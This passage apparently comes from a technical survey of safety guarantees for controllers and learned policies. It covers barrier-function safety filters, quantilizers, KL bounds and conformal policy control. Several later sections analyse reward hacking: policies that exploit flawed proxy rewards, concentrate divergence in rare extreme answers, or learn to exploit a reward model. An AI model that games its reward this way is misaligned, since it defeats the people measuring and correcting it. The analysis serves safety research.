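For many machines the rate of change of the state has the form $F(x) + G(x)u$, so the action enters linearly. The chain rule then gives $\dot h = \nabla h \cdot F + (\nabla h \cdot G)u$. Writing $p = \nabla h \cdot F + \gamma h$ and $q = \nabla h \cdot G$ turns the condition into $p + qu \ge 0$. If the proposed action satisfies this, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the edge, where $p + qu = 0$, and the shortest way there runs along $q$:

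$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} - \frac{p + q\,u_{\text{nom}}}{\|q\|^2}\, q^{\top} .$$

For the car at 45 m, $q = v/a = 2.5$ and $p = -20 + 10 = -10$. If the controller proposes braking at 1 m/s², then $p + q\,u_{\text{nom}} = -7.5$, and the filter adds $7.5/2.5 = 3$ m/s², for a total of 4 m/s². The filter leaves a proposal of 6 m/s² unchanged. With several actions and several limits, the solution has no such short formula, but the problem is still a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

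Ames and colleagues tested filters of this kind in simulations of cruise control and lane keeping. The lane-keeping filter holds a car within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane. Its barrier function subtracts the car's sideways stopping distance, which is the square of its sideways speed divided by twice the permitted sideways acceleration.

### Checking an escape plan

At each control cycle, a predictive safety filter checks whether the machine, after taking the proposed action, could still reach a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as those in which the car is stationary. The path there must satisfy the constraints throughout. This check avoids the need to compute a large safe set in advance.

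Suppose the car's filter runs every 0.1 seconds and its escape plan is full braking. At 28 m and 20 m/s, the controller proposes not to brake. The car would then be at 26 m one cycle later and could still stop in 25 m, so the filter accepts. At 26 m, the same proposal would take the car to 24 m, where it could no longer stop in time. The filter rejects it and brakes fully, as the demonstrator did. It can rely on this plan because it checked it one cycle earlier, before accepting the previous action. By the same reasoning, every later cycle also begins with a working escape plan.

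This scheme, in which the filter simulates one fixed escape policy, is called model predictive shielding, and is one of three designs that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter instead searches for a new plan at every cycle and chooses the one whose first action is closest to the proposal. At 26 m, for example, it would be enough to brake at about 4 m/s² for the first 0.1 seconds and fully after that. If the search finds no plan, the filter keeps following the last one that worked.

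The F-16's backup manoeuvre is also an escape of this kind. Escape plans make the preparation easier but require more computation while the machine is running. A poor escape policy also makes the filter intervene more often than necessary, because the policy cannot escape from states that a better one could handle.

### Closeness in the opposite role

Training with a KL penalty maximises reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In safety filtering, closeness is the objective instead of the penalty, because the filter chooses the action closest to the nominal controller's that keeps the system in the safe set. Both methods can use the same measure of closeness, since with equal Gaussian noise around both actions the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance that the filter minimises.

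In a safety filter, staying close to the nominal controller preserves performance but adds nothing to the safety guarantee. The filtered system stays in the safe set even if the nominal controller is an untrained network, a student driver or a program written to cause a crash. With a KL penalty, the reference policy itself has to be safe, because the trained policy inherits its behavior.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this separation in a simulator. They trained a four-rotor drone to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling, so following the loop perfectly would have broken the constraint. A filter built into the policy kept all test flights below the ceiling. When the team removed the filter after training, none of the flights was safe. When they added a filter to a policy trained without one, all the flights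 were safe, but the drone followed the loop 41–45% less accurately than a drone whose policy was trained together with its filter.

### Limits on average harm

Reinforcement learning often uses the weaker form of the constraint definition, which limits expected harm. In its standard version, the constrained Markov decision process, the designers set a budget $b$ for the expected sum of the costs $c$ along a path:

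$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le b .$$

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods that aim for hard invariance instead, where the constraint holds at every step of every path.

The budget limits an average over drives and starting points, so it may not show where the harm occurs. Suppose each collision costs one and ends the drive, and the budget is one collision per hundred drives. A policy meets this budget if it never crashes on 99 of 100 equally busy roads and crashes every time on the last. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out more generally in *Safe Score Matching* that individual paths can violate the constraint even when training has found the best policy the budget allows. If the cost also depends on severity, a few bad crashes and many light ones can have the same average cost.

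An average is sometimes the only realistic requirement. If a tyre can burst at any moment, no policy can rule out every collision, so a definition that requires this would classify every moving car as unsafe. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic limits reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may occasionally damage something. They are more sceptical of such limits for self-driving cars, because a car that fails systematically in a rare situation can still look safe in the statistics.

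### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that a filtered system stays safe applies only when its assumptions hold. Hsu and colleagues describe a guarantee as a list of conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified kind of failure, and they reject the complaint that such methods promise absolute safety.

Someone has to know the constraint and write it down, because a filter doesn't protect against hazards that its constraints leave out, such as the other aircraft in the F-16 example. Specifying the constraint is even harder when engineers would have to learn it from data, as with the filters for chatbot conversations that *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes.

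The filter also needs a model of how the machine moves, with a known limit on the model's error. If a wet road cuts the available braking from 8 to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that assumed 8 m/s² and intervened only at 25 m would let it hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. If engineers know that braking never falls below 5 m/s², they can use that number in $h$ to restore the guarantee, but the car will then keep longer gaps on dry roads. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small departures from the assumed model can make a predictive filter fail, and add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), barrier functions can also tolerate some error, since under suitable conditions a disturbed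 system can still remain in a somewhat larger set than the original. This is acceptable if the engineers left a margin around the real hazard.

The state must be observable, or at least known within limits. If the distance sensor reads 2 m too high, a car that follows the demonstrator's rule starts braking at 24 m and crashes exactly as the late policy did. Hsu and colleagues show that a filter can handle unseen parts of a static environment if it only permits actions that leave the robot able to stop within the space it has already found to be free. In fog that hides everything beyond 9 m, this rule would limit the car to 12 m/s. The rule would not protect a pedestrian who steps into the free space, because the proof assumes that nothing else moves.

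Finally, the machine needs enough control authority, meaning that its actuators must be strong enough to do what the condition requires. Ames and colleagues first built their cruise control on the rule of thumb of keeping a gap of 1.8 seconds to the vehicle in front. It worked in simulation only because they set no limit on the braking force, and the car exceeded the usual comfort limits. At 30 m/s, the rule allows a gap of 54 m, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. They therefore built a second barrier function that accounted for the force limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for whether a filter for a linear system will always have a permitted action, since safety limits and actuator limits can conflict and leave it with none. *Physical AI*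 (2026), a survey, adds that a filter needs a fallback for when its optimisation fails.

### How far the methods scale

The limit of about six variables applies to exact calculations on a grid. Recent work avoids this limit either by training a neural network to approximate the reachability calculation or by using escape plans that need no grid.

Neural approximations can handle the largest systems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. It also applies its method to a racing task in which each observation contains more than 16,000 numbers.

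An approximate safe set can include states that aren't safe, and then the proof no longer applies. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a trained network marked part of the hazard as safe. Further training to make a standard network pass formal verification often left it with no safe states, particularly for a robot arm and a unicycle, a simple model of a steered vehicle. The paper's network design kept a usable safe set that passed verification. *ConDR* (2026) trains its network to overestimate the unsafe set so that it covers all of the true one, which leads to more false alarms.

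Yun and colleagues used escape plans for their quadrotor, whose state has ten variables. They certified only a small set of states around steady flight and trained a policy to return the drone to that set quickly. The escape policy needs no certificate because the filter simulates each escape before relying on it. With the filter, all 10,000 simulated flights stayed below the ceiling. Two methods based on constrained Markov decision processes kept 58.6% and 70.0% of flights below it. Training with a heavy penalty for violations kept 99.9% below it, with a worst violation of only 4 mm, but the drone followed the loop about half as accurately as with the filter, and the method didn't guarantee that it would stay below the ceiling.

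The filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor. The unicycle is simple enough that its largest safe set can be calculated exactly, so Yun and colleagues could measure how much of it the learned escapes preserved. On the cross-section they examined, the figure was 98.18%. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known and that control decisions are frequent enough. The timing matters, since a competing shielding method violated the unicycle's constraints in 2.2% of episodes when tested with control decisions at fixed intervals.

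For linear systems with convex constraints, filters already run on industrial hardware. Wabersich and colleagues tested theirs on an electric motor drive that needs a new decision every 150 microseconds, and the slowest decision took 28.04 microseconds. They also offer a faster neural approximation for tighter time limits, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

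## When does closeness to a safe reference guarantee safety?

Staying close to a safe reference can guarantee safety without a list of hazards or a model of the machine, both of which a safety filter needs. The argument is strongest when the limit on deviation from the reference applies to each action separately.

### A cap on every action

Suppose a likelihood-ratio cap of $k$ holds, so the new policy makes no action more than $k$ times as likely as the reference does. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action causes, and is never negative, then

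$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(a)] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) &\le \sum_a k\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a) \\
&= k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(a)] .
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality still holds when averaged over situations. If the reference poisons one patient in 10,000 and the pharmacy tolerates one in 1,000, a cap of 10 is enough. Nobody has to know which actions are dangerous. The same cap limits every other kind of harm to ten times the reference's rate, including kinds nobody has thought of.

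The proof also works for whole sequences of actions. The probability of a drive is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the probability of what happens on the road after it. What happens after an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, so the road probabilities cancel in the ratio of the drive's probabilities under the two policies. Engineers can therefore check the cap without modelling the car or the road.

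*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes a use of this bound for copyright. The reference is a generative model trained without access to a particular work. The bound limits the new model's probability of violating that work's copyright to a multiple of the reference's probability of doing so.

The bound fails if harm can be negative. If cures could offset poisonings, a reference that cured and poisoned equally often would have an average harm of zero, and a policy within the cap could keep the poisonings and drop the cures.

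### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented a design for AI systems based on this bound. Her quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by a proxy reward and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$. Actions in that fraction become at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference, and the others never occur. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, choosing from the top 10% of actions therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times the reference's, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

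In the chatbot example, the reward model gave its highest score to a wrong answer that the reference gave 1% of the time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would give that answer 10% of the time and the thorough, correct one 90% of the time. The best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ gave the wrong answer 12% of the time and the thorough, correct one 47% of the time. The quantilizer gives the wrong answer less often and the correct one more often, even though its KL divergence from the reference is about four times as large (1.25 nats compared with 0.30).

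A quantilizer also earns the most proxy reward that its cap allows. Under a cap of 10, a policy maximizes proxy reward by making the highest-scoring actions ten times as likely as they are under the reference, until the probabilities add up to one. If a policy exceeds the cap on even one action, it loses the guarantee, because all of the reference's harm might come from that action. So the cap is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee when people know the reference's average harm but nothing about which actions cause it.

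Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In one task, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to hop forward without falling. In all three tasks, programs that maximised the proxy exploited its flaws and achieved less of the real aim than the quantilizers did. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These results don't test the bound, because Carey approximated each quantilizer with a neural network trained on the best-scoring recordings of human play, and such a network can exceed the cap.

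Someone also has to choose $q$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting it seems to improve performance but also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### What a KL limit guarantees about one event

Most training methods limit the KL divergence instead of the largest ratio. This also limits the probability of any single event, such as a collision. Let $p$ be the event's probability under the reference and $P$ its probability under the new policy. If we sort the actions into those that cause the event and those that don't, the divergence splits exactly into three parts:

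$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \left[ P \log \frac{P}{p} + (1-P) \log \frac{1-P}{1-p} \right] + P\,\mathrm{KL}_{1} + (1-P)\,\mathrm{KL}_{2} .$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_1$ compares how the two policies choose among the actions that cause the event, and $\mathrm{KL}_2$ does the same for the remaining actions. Neither can be negative, so the part in square brackets can't exceed the total. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never increases the divergence.

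Pinsker's inequality is a simpler but looser version. As functions of $P$, the part in brackets and $2(P-p)^2$ are both zero at $P = p$, and so are their slopes. The first has a second derivative of $1/(P(1-P))$, which is at least 4, and the second has a second derivative of exactly 4. The part in brackets is therefore never the smaller of the two, which gives

$$P \le p + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} .$$

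For the two pharmacy policies, which are 0.025 nats apart, the square root is 0.11, so no event can be more than 11 percentage points more likely under the new policy. This limit is informative for an event that already happens half the time, but much less so for one that happens once in a million times. The exact inequality lowers the limit on the rare event's probability to about 0.35%, which is still 3,500 times its rate under the reference policy.

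At a KL divergence of 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality gives no information, because its ceiling is at least 100%. The exact inequality still gives a useful ceiling, but a high one. At the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful text, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy could have a probability of about 76% under the trained policy.

### The same event under four distances

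If a policy can make any behaviour at most 10 times as likely as the reference does, a one-in-a-million event under the reference stays at or below one in 100,000. To compare other distances fairly with this cap, we can set the limit on each to the largest value that any policy within the cap can reach. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ reaches all of these maximum values, since it makes a tenth of the reference's behaviour ten times as likely and drops the rest.

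The chi-squared divergence is the average likelihood ratio under the new policy, minus one, so its largest value is $10 - 1 = 9$. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, which gives $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same event. The quantilizer raises the combined probability of the actions it keeps from 0.1 to 1, so the total variation is 0.9.

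Each of these limits on its own allows the rare event to become far more likely than the cap does. For chi-squared, merging the actions into two groups gives

$$\frac{(P-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le 9, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P \le 10^{-6} + 3\sqrt{10^{-6}} \approx 0.003 .$$

For KL, a probability of 0.2 is just within the limit:

$$0.2 \log \frac{0.2}{10^{-6}} + 0.8 \log \frac{0.8}{1 - 10^{-6}} \approx 2.44 - 0.18 = 2.26 .$$

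For total variation, the ceiling is simply $10^{-6} + 0.9$.

| Limit | Highest probability of the event | Multiple of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cap of 10 | 0.001% | 10 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| KL divergence of 2.3 nats | 20% | 200,000 |
| Total variation of 0.9 | 90% | 900,000 |

The cap limits the largest ratio, whereas an average can stay low despite one large ratio if the ratios for other actions are small. The policy in the KL row makes the event 200,000 times as likely, but KL averages the logarithms of the ratios. The logarithm here is only 12.2, and the event accounts for only a fifth of the policy's actions. Chi-squared averages the ratios themselves, so a ratio of 3,000 reaches the limit even when the event's probability is only 0.003. Total variation is calculated from differences in probability rather than ratios.

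*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of distances with a parameter that sets how heavily to count large ratios between the policy's action probabilities and the reference's. One extreme of this parameter produces a quantilizer, while other settings let a policy make some actions much more likely than the reference does.

A KL limit can work almost like a cap if the logarithm of the ratio is nearly the same for almost all of the new policy's actions. Under that condition, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves that an event's probability under the new policy is at most a multiple of its probability under the reference, plus a small failure term for the exceptional actions. The policy in the KL row doesn't meet the condition, because the logarithm is 12.2 for a fifth of its actions and −0.2 for the rest.

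### Conservative policy improvement

A related guarantee limits how much performance a policy can lose when it changes by a small amount. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that estimate the value of each action under the current policy and then switch to the actions that look best. A complete switch can make the policy much worse if the estimates are wrong in some states. Their remedy was to mix a small share $w$ of the candidate policy into the old one:

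$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + w\,\pi_{\text{cand}} .$$

Over $T$ steps, the new policy has at most a $wT$ chance of ever following the candidate, so the probability of an accident can't rise by more than $wT$. With a share $w$ of one in 10,000 and 100 steps, that limit is one percentage point. More generally, a policy's risk is at most the reference's risk plus a penalty for its distance from the reference.

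Kakade and Langford's theorem also takes account of the improvement that the candidate may bring:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge \frac{w}{1-\gamma}\left(A - \frac{2 w \gamma \varepsilon}{1 - \gamma(1-w)}\right).$$

Performance $\eta$ is the average reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^t$. The policy advantage $A$ measures how much better the candidate's actions are than the old policy's, averaged over the states the old policy visits. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the average difference in any single state.

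The $\varepsilon$ term is a penalty that accounts for the new policy visiting somewhat different states, where the candidate may do badly. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that similar policies visit similar states, so one policy's action values can predict the other's performance.

The guaranteed steps are small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $A$ is 0.1, Kakade and Langford's rule mixes in 0.25% of the candidate and guarantees an improvement of 0.00125. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that earlier versions of the method lose this guarantee for each step when they approximate the values, for example with a neural network, and aims to restore it. The theorem also concerns reward, so it limits harm only to the extent that the reward function penalizes it.

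### Conformal Policy Control

The method of Prinster and colleagues, called Conformal Policy Control, measures harm directly. It needs a reference whose risk is already acceptable, records of the reference's actions with a loss for each, an optimised policy that may be unsafe, and a risk tolerance $\alpha$. It relies on an identity known as importance weighting:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\,c(a)\right].$$

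Suppose the pharmacy has records of 100 patients, five of whom received poison from the right-hand bottle. The new policy chooses that bottle 1% of the time instead of 5%, so each poisoning gets a weight of $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. The estimated risk is therefore $5 \times 0.2 / 100 = 1\%$. If the contents of the bottles are swapped, the records contain 95 poisonings, each with a weight of $0.99/0.95$, and the estimated risk is 99%.

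Both estimates are correct, although the policies are 0.025 nats apart in both cases. The information about harm comes from the recorded losses. The ratios only adapt the estimate from the reference to the new policy, and closeness keeps the ratios small enough that a few records don't dominate the estimate.

An obvious way to use the identity would be to estimate the risk of many candidates and deploy the most ambitious one that appears safe. This is biased, because a candidate can pass by luck. Prinster and colleagues instead build a single family of policies between the reference and the optimised policy $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, controlled by a threshold $\tau$ on the likelihood ratio:

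$$\pi_{\tau}(a) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_{\text{opt}}(a),\; \tau\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)}{\psi} .$$

Dividing by $\psi$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but it also changes the cap from $\tau$ to $\tau/\psi$, which can be much higher. For the chatbot, suppose the optimised policy is the one that gives the wrong answer 99% of the time.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Brief and correct | Thorough and correct | Confident and wrong |
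|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| 1 | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 9% | 91% |

The lowest threshold reproduces the reference. A user who tolerates wrong answers 5% of the time could use a threshold of 0.01, which almost triples the share of thorough answers. At a threshold of 10, the wrong answer is about 91 times as likely as under the reference.

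In practice, the program has to estimate the unknown percentages in the last column from records. It starts at the lowest threshold and moves up, reweighting the recorded losses each time. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary action with the worst possible loss and the largest weight any action could have. It stops when the estimate exceeds $\alpha$ and keeps the last threshold that passed. It searches upward because risk can rise and then fall again as the threshold increases, so a search from the top might stop too early.

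The imaginary action means that larger deviations from the reference require more data. With 99 records and no violations, the estimate is $1/100 = 1\%$ at the lowest threshold, where every weight is one. If some action could have a weight of 10 while the recorded weights still average one, the estimate rises to $10/109$, or about 9%. Bringing it back down to 1% would take 990 records without violations.

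When the chatbot is in use, rejection sampling enforces the threshold. The program draws an answer from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1, \tau\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{opt}})$, and otherwise draws again. This rule uses only the two policies' probabilities. With a threshold of 0.1, the program always accepts either correct answer and accepts the wrong one about once in 1,000 times. Because the optimised policy almost always proposes the wrong one, each accepted answer takes about 90 draws. Drawing from the reference instead, with a matching acceptance rule, would take about nine. Neither method requires retraining, and the user can change $\alpha$ later.

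The guarantee holds for a limited number of records. If losses lie between zero and $B$, the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\, s ,$$

where $s$ limits how much, in relative terms, the chosen threshold changes on average when one record replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $B = 1$ and $s = 0.05$, the limit is 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so in practice the method approximates them. The guarantee is also an average over situations and over possible sets of records, so it doesn't show that a particular answer is safe for a particular patient.

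Prinster and colleagues tested a related calibration method, one without the likelihood-ratio threshold, on medical questions. A program removed claims with low confidence scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, and the loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. The method kept this fraction at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%, and it kept at least as many true claims as the two methods they compared it with. GPT-3.5-Turbo decided which claims were false by checking them against reference answers, so the result depends on how accurately it judged them.

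The first test of the full method is in active learning, where a program chooses which data to learn from. The three datasets covered robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The team invented a constraint that made unusual records more likely to be off limits, though the program was also most uncertain about these records. The method kept violations at the 20% target while reducing prediction errors. Errors were sometimes lower than without any control, perhaps because the program wasted less effort on forbidden records.

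The team tested biomolecular design on artificial puzzles that imitate the search for better proteins. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and those that broke hidden rules counted as infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. With control, the user could set the infeasibility rate, and the designs still improved. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control. But an infeasible sequence in this test only wastes a trial, and few people would accept such a tolerance for a car or a medicine, where a failure could injure someone.

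The team also compared the method with a standard program for searching under unknown constraints. The standard program exceeded the 40% target for violations at all three settings they tried, while the controlled version stayed well below it and found designs that were about as good or slightly better.

### What the guarantees assume

To turn any of these bounds into a claim about safety, four assumptions have to hold:

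- The reference is safe. A cap multiplies the reference's risk, and the other bounds add to it or start from it. A cap of 10 on a reference that poisons five patients in 100 would allow 50. Prinster and colleagues accept any reference, even a uniformly random one, as long as its true risk is at most $\alpha$.
- The policy in the formula is the one that earned the safety record. People may trust human drivers, while engineers calculate ratios against a model that imitates them and may give rare actions different probabilities. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from in the first place.
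- Situations arise as often as they did before. The ratios correct for a change in how the policy acts, but not for a change in the patients or roads it encounters. Prinster and colleagues write that such a shift may require a new calibration.
- The distance covers whole trajectories. Caps on single steps multiply, so a cap of 1.1 at each of 50 steps allows some sequences to become 117 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. KL divergences add up instead, and 0.01 nats per word comes to 5 nats over 500 words. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) therefore sets a single budget for the total divergence of a language model's output from that of a safe model, which learned only from permissively licensed text.

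## How can a policy stay close to a safe reference and still cause harm?

A policy can stay within a limit on average divergence from a safe reference and still cause harm. It can put its whole change into a few very rare answers. Small changes in its actions can also lead to very different situations over time. Finally, the average may leave out the inputs on which the policy changed most.

### Rare answers with extreme scores

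Suppose the proxy reward $U$ of an answer is its true value $V$ plus an error $X$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a small KL divergence from the reference policy limits this error. Their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A quantity has a heavy tail if its probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential curve $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Financial returns are a well-known example.

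They proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs the policy. It picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of the answers that score above $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is a fixed number. Those answers score at least $t$, so they contribute at least $c$ to the average wherever the threshold is. For a high threshold, the cost in nats is about

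$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(X > t)} .$$

Answers above a higher threshold $t$ are rarer, so the ratio is larger. But with a heavy tail, the logarithm of the ratio grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence from the reference policy shrinks towards zero.

Take an error with $P(X > t) = 1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$. Errors above $t$ then average $2t$. Raising the chance of exceeding 10,000 from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$ adds about $10^{-3} \times 20{,}000 = 20$ to the proxy reward and costs

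$$10^{-3} \log \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \log 0.999 \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010 = 0.0105 \text{ nats}.$$

Higher thresholds give the same gain for less.

| Threshold | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Added proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 20 | 0.0105 nats |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 0.00015 nats |
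| 100,000,000 | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 20 | 0.000002 nats |

If the tail were exponential, with $P(X > t) = e^{-t}$, the cheapest way to add 20 would cost about 17 nats.

Nearly all of the new policy's answers are the same as before, so their true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In their theorem the policy fails to improve on the reference, but whether it does harm depends on what the rare answers contain. In the second row of the table, an answer that the reference gives once in a trillion times appears once in 100,000 times. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would give it 10,000 times a day, instead of about once in three years. That increase may not matter if the answer is gibberish, but it matters a great deal if the answer explains how to make a poison.

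The problem also arises with methods that don't use KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues studied a program that keeps only the answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the kept answers are on average no better than the reference's once the threshold is high enough, because a very high proxy reward then almost always comes from an extreme error. A quantilizer's limit on harm still holds here, but lowering $q$ raises that limit and eventually brings no improvement.

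### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. Only the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

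Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the team also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chatbot would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this text 1% of the time would be 13.4 nats from the chatbot and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a tiny divergence produces a large gain. The search covered a minute part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out higher scores elsewhere.

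A bounded reward removes the problem, because no answer can score high enough to make up for being rare. But bounds can also create problems. If engineers cap the profits and losses used to reward a trading program, the program receives the same penalty for a huge loss as for one that just reaches the cap.

Even with heavy tails, training may never find the policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues expect that a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence would usually lead to high reward and high divergence together. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence. Once a policy reaches that limit, training can still raise the score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can make room for this under the limit by letting the quality of the other answers fall.

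### Overoptimisation with ordinary errors

Light tails don't rule out a loss of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against small reward models. When the policy moved too far from its starting point, its true performance began to fall, which they called overoptimisation.

The theory of Kwa and colleagues predicts instead that lowering the KL penalty should keep raising the true value if the errors are light-tailed and independent of that value. Their preferred explanation for the difference is that the errors are not independent. Whatever fools a small reward model, such as flattery, may also make the answer worse. They also give an example in which the errors follow a bell curve and average zero, but occur only for middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors rather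 than to excellent answers. They don't rule out that the reward models in the 2023 experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ran a similar experiment. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters against a reward model with 70 million, and treated a reward model with 8 billion as the truth. The reference scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The result with a KL penalty depended heavily on the coefficient:

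| KL coefficient | True reward (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 |

Weak KL penalties let the policy become worse than the reference, and the strongest one tested removed the improvement. Even the best coefficient was unreliable across five runs that differed only in their random starting points. In the median run, an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to the reference's 51.5% of the time. This figure ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, and the lowest came from a run that had learned to exploit the reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how far that run had moved from the reference, so it shows that a KL penalty can fail, but not that the policy was still close to the reference when it did.

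### Small mistakes that add up

A policy can also choose almost the same actions as the reference and still end up in a different situation. Suppose a learned driver steers slightly too far left. The camera now shows the road from an angle that the demonstrator, who stayed in the middle of the lane, never recorded. The learned driver is more likely to make a mistake from this angle, and the next mistake takes the car further from the demonstrations.

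Ross and Bagnell put a limit on this compounding error in 2010. Suppose that in the states the demonstrator visits, the learned policy picks a different action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that a bad step costs at most one. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$, and that mistake can spoil every step from then on. Over $T$ steps, the expected extra cost is therefore at most

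$$\varepsilon\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2 .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, this allows an average of half a bad step in a drive of 100 steps, and 50 bad steps in a drive of 1,000. A drive ten times as long can have about a hundred times as many bad steps. The growth is slower for harm that can happen only once. If a crash ends the drive, the extra chance of a crash is at most $\varepsilon T$, which is 10% over 1,000 steps.

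Ross, Gordon and Bagnell improved on this in 2011 with DAgger. The learned policy drives, the demonstrator labels the situations it gets into with the correct action, and training continues on those labels. $\varepsilon$ is then the error rate on the states that the learned policy itself visits. If one mistake adds at most $u$ bad steps when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the limit becomes $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 3$, the drive of 1,000 steps has at most 0.3 extra bad steps on average instead of 50. But if the demonstrator can't recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the limit quadratic in $T$ again.

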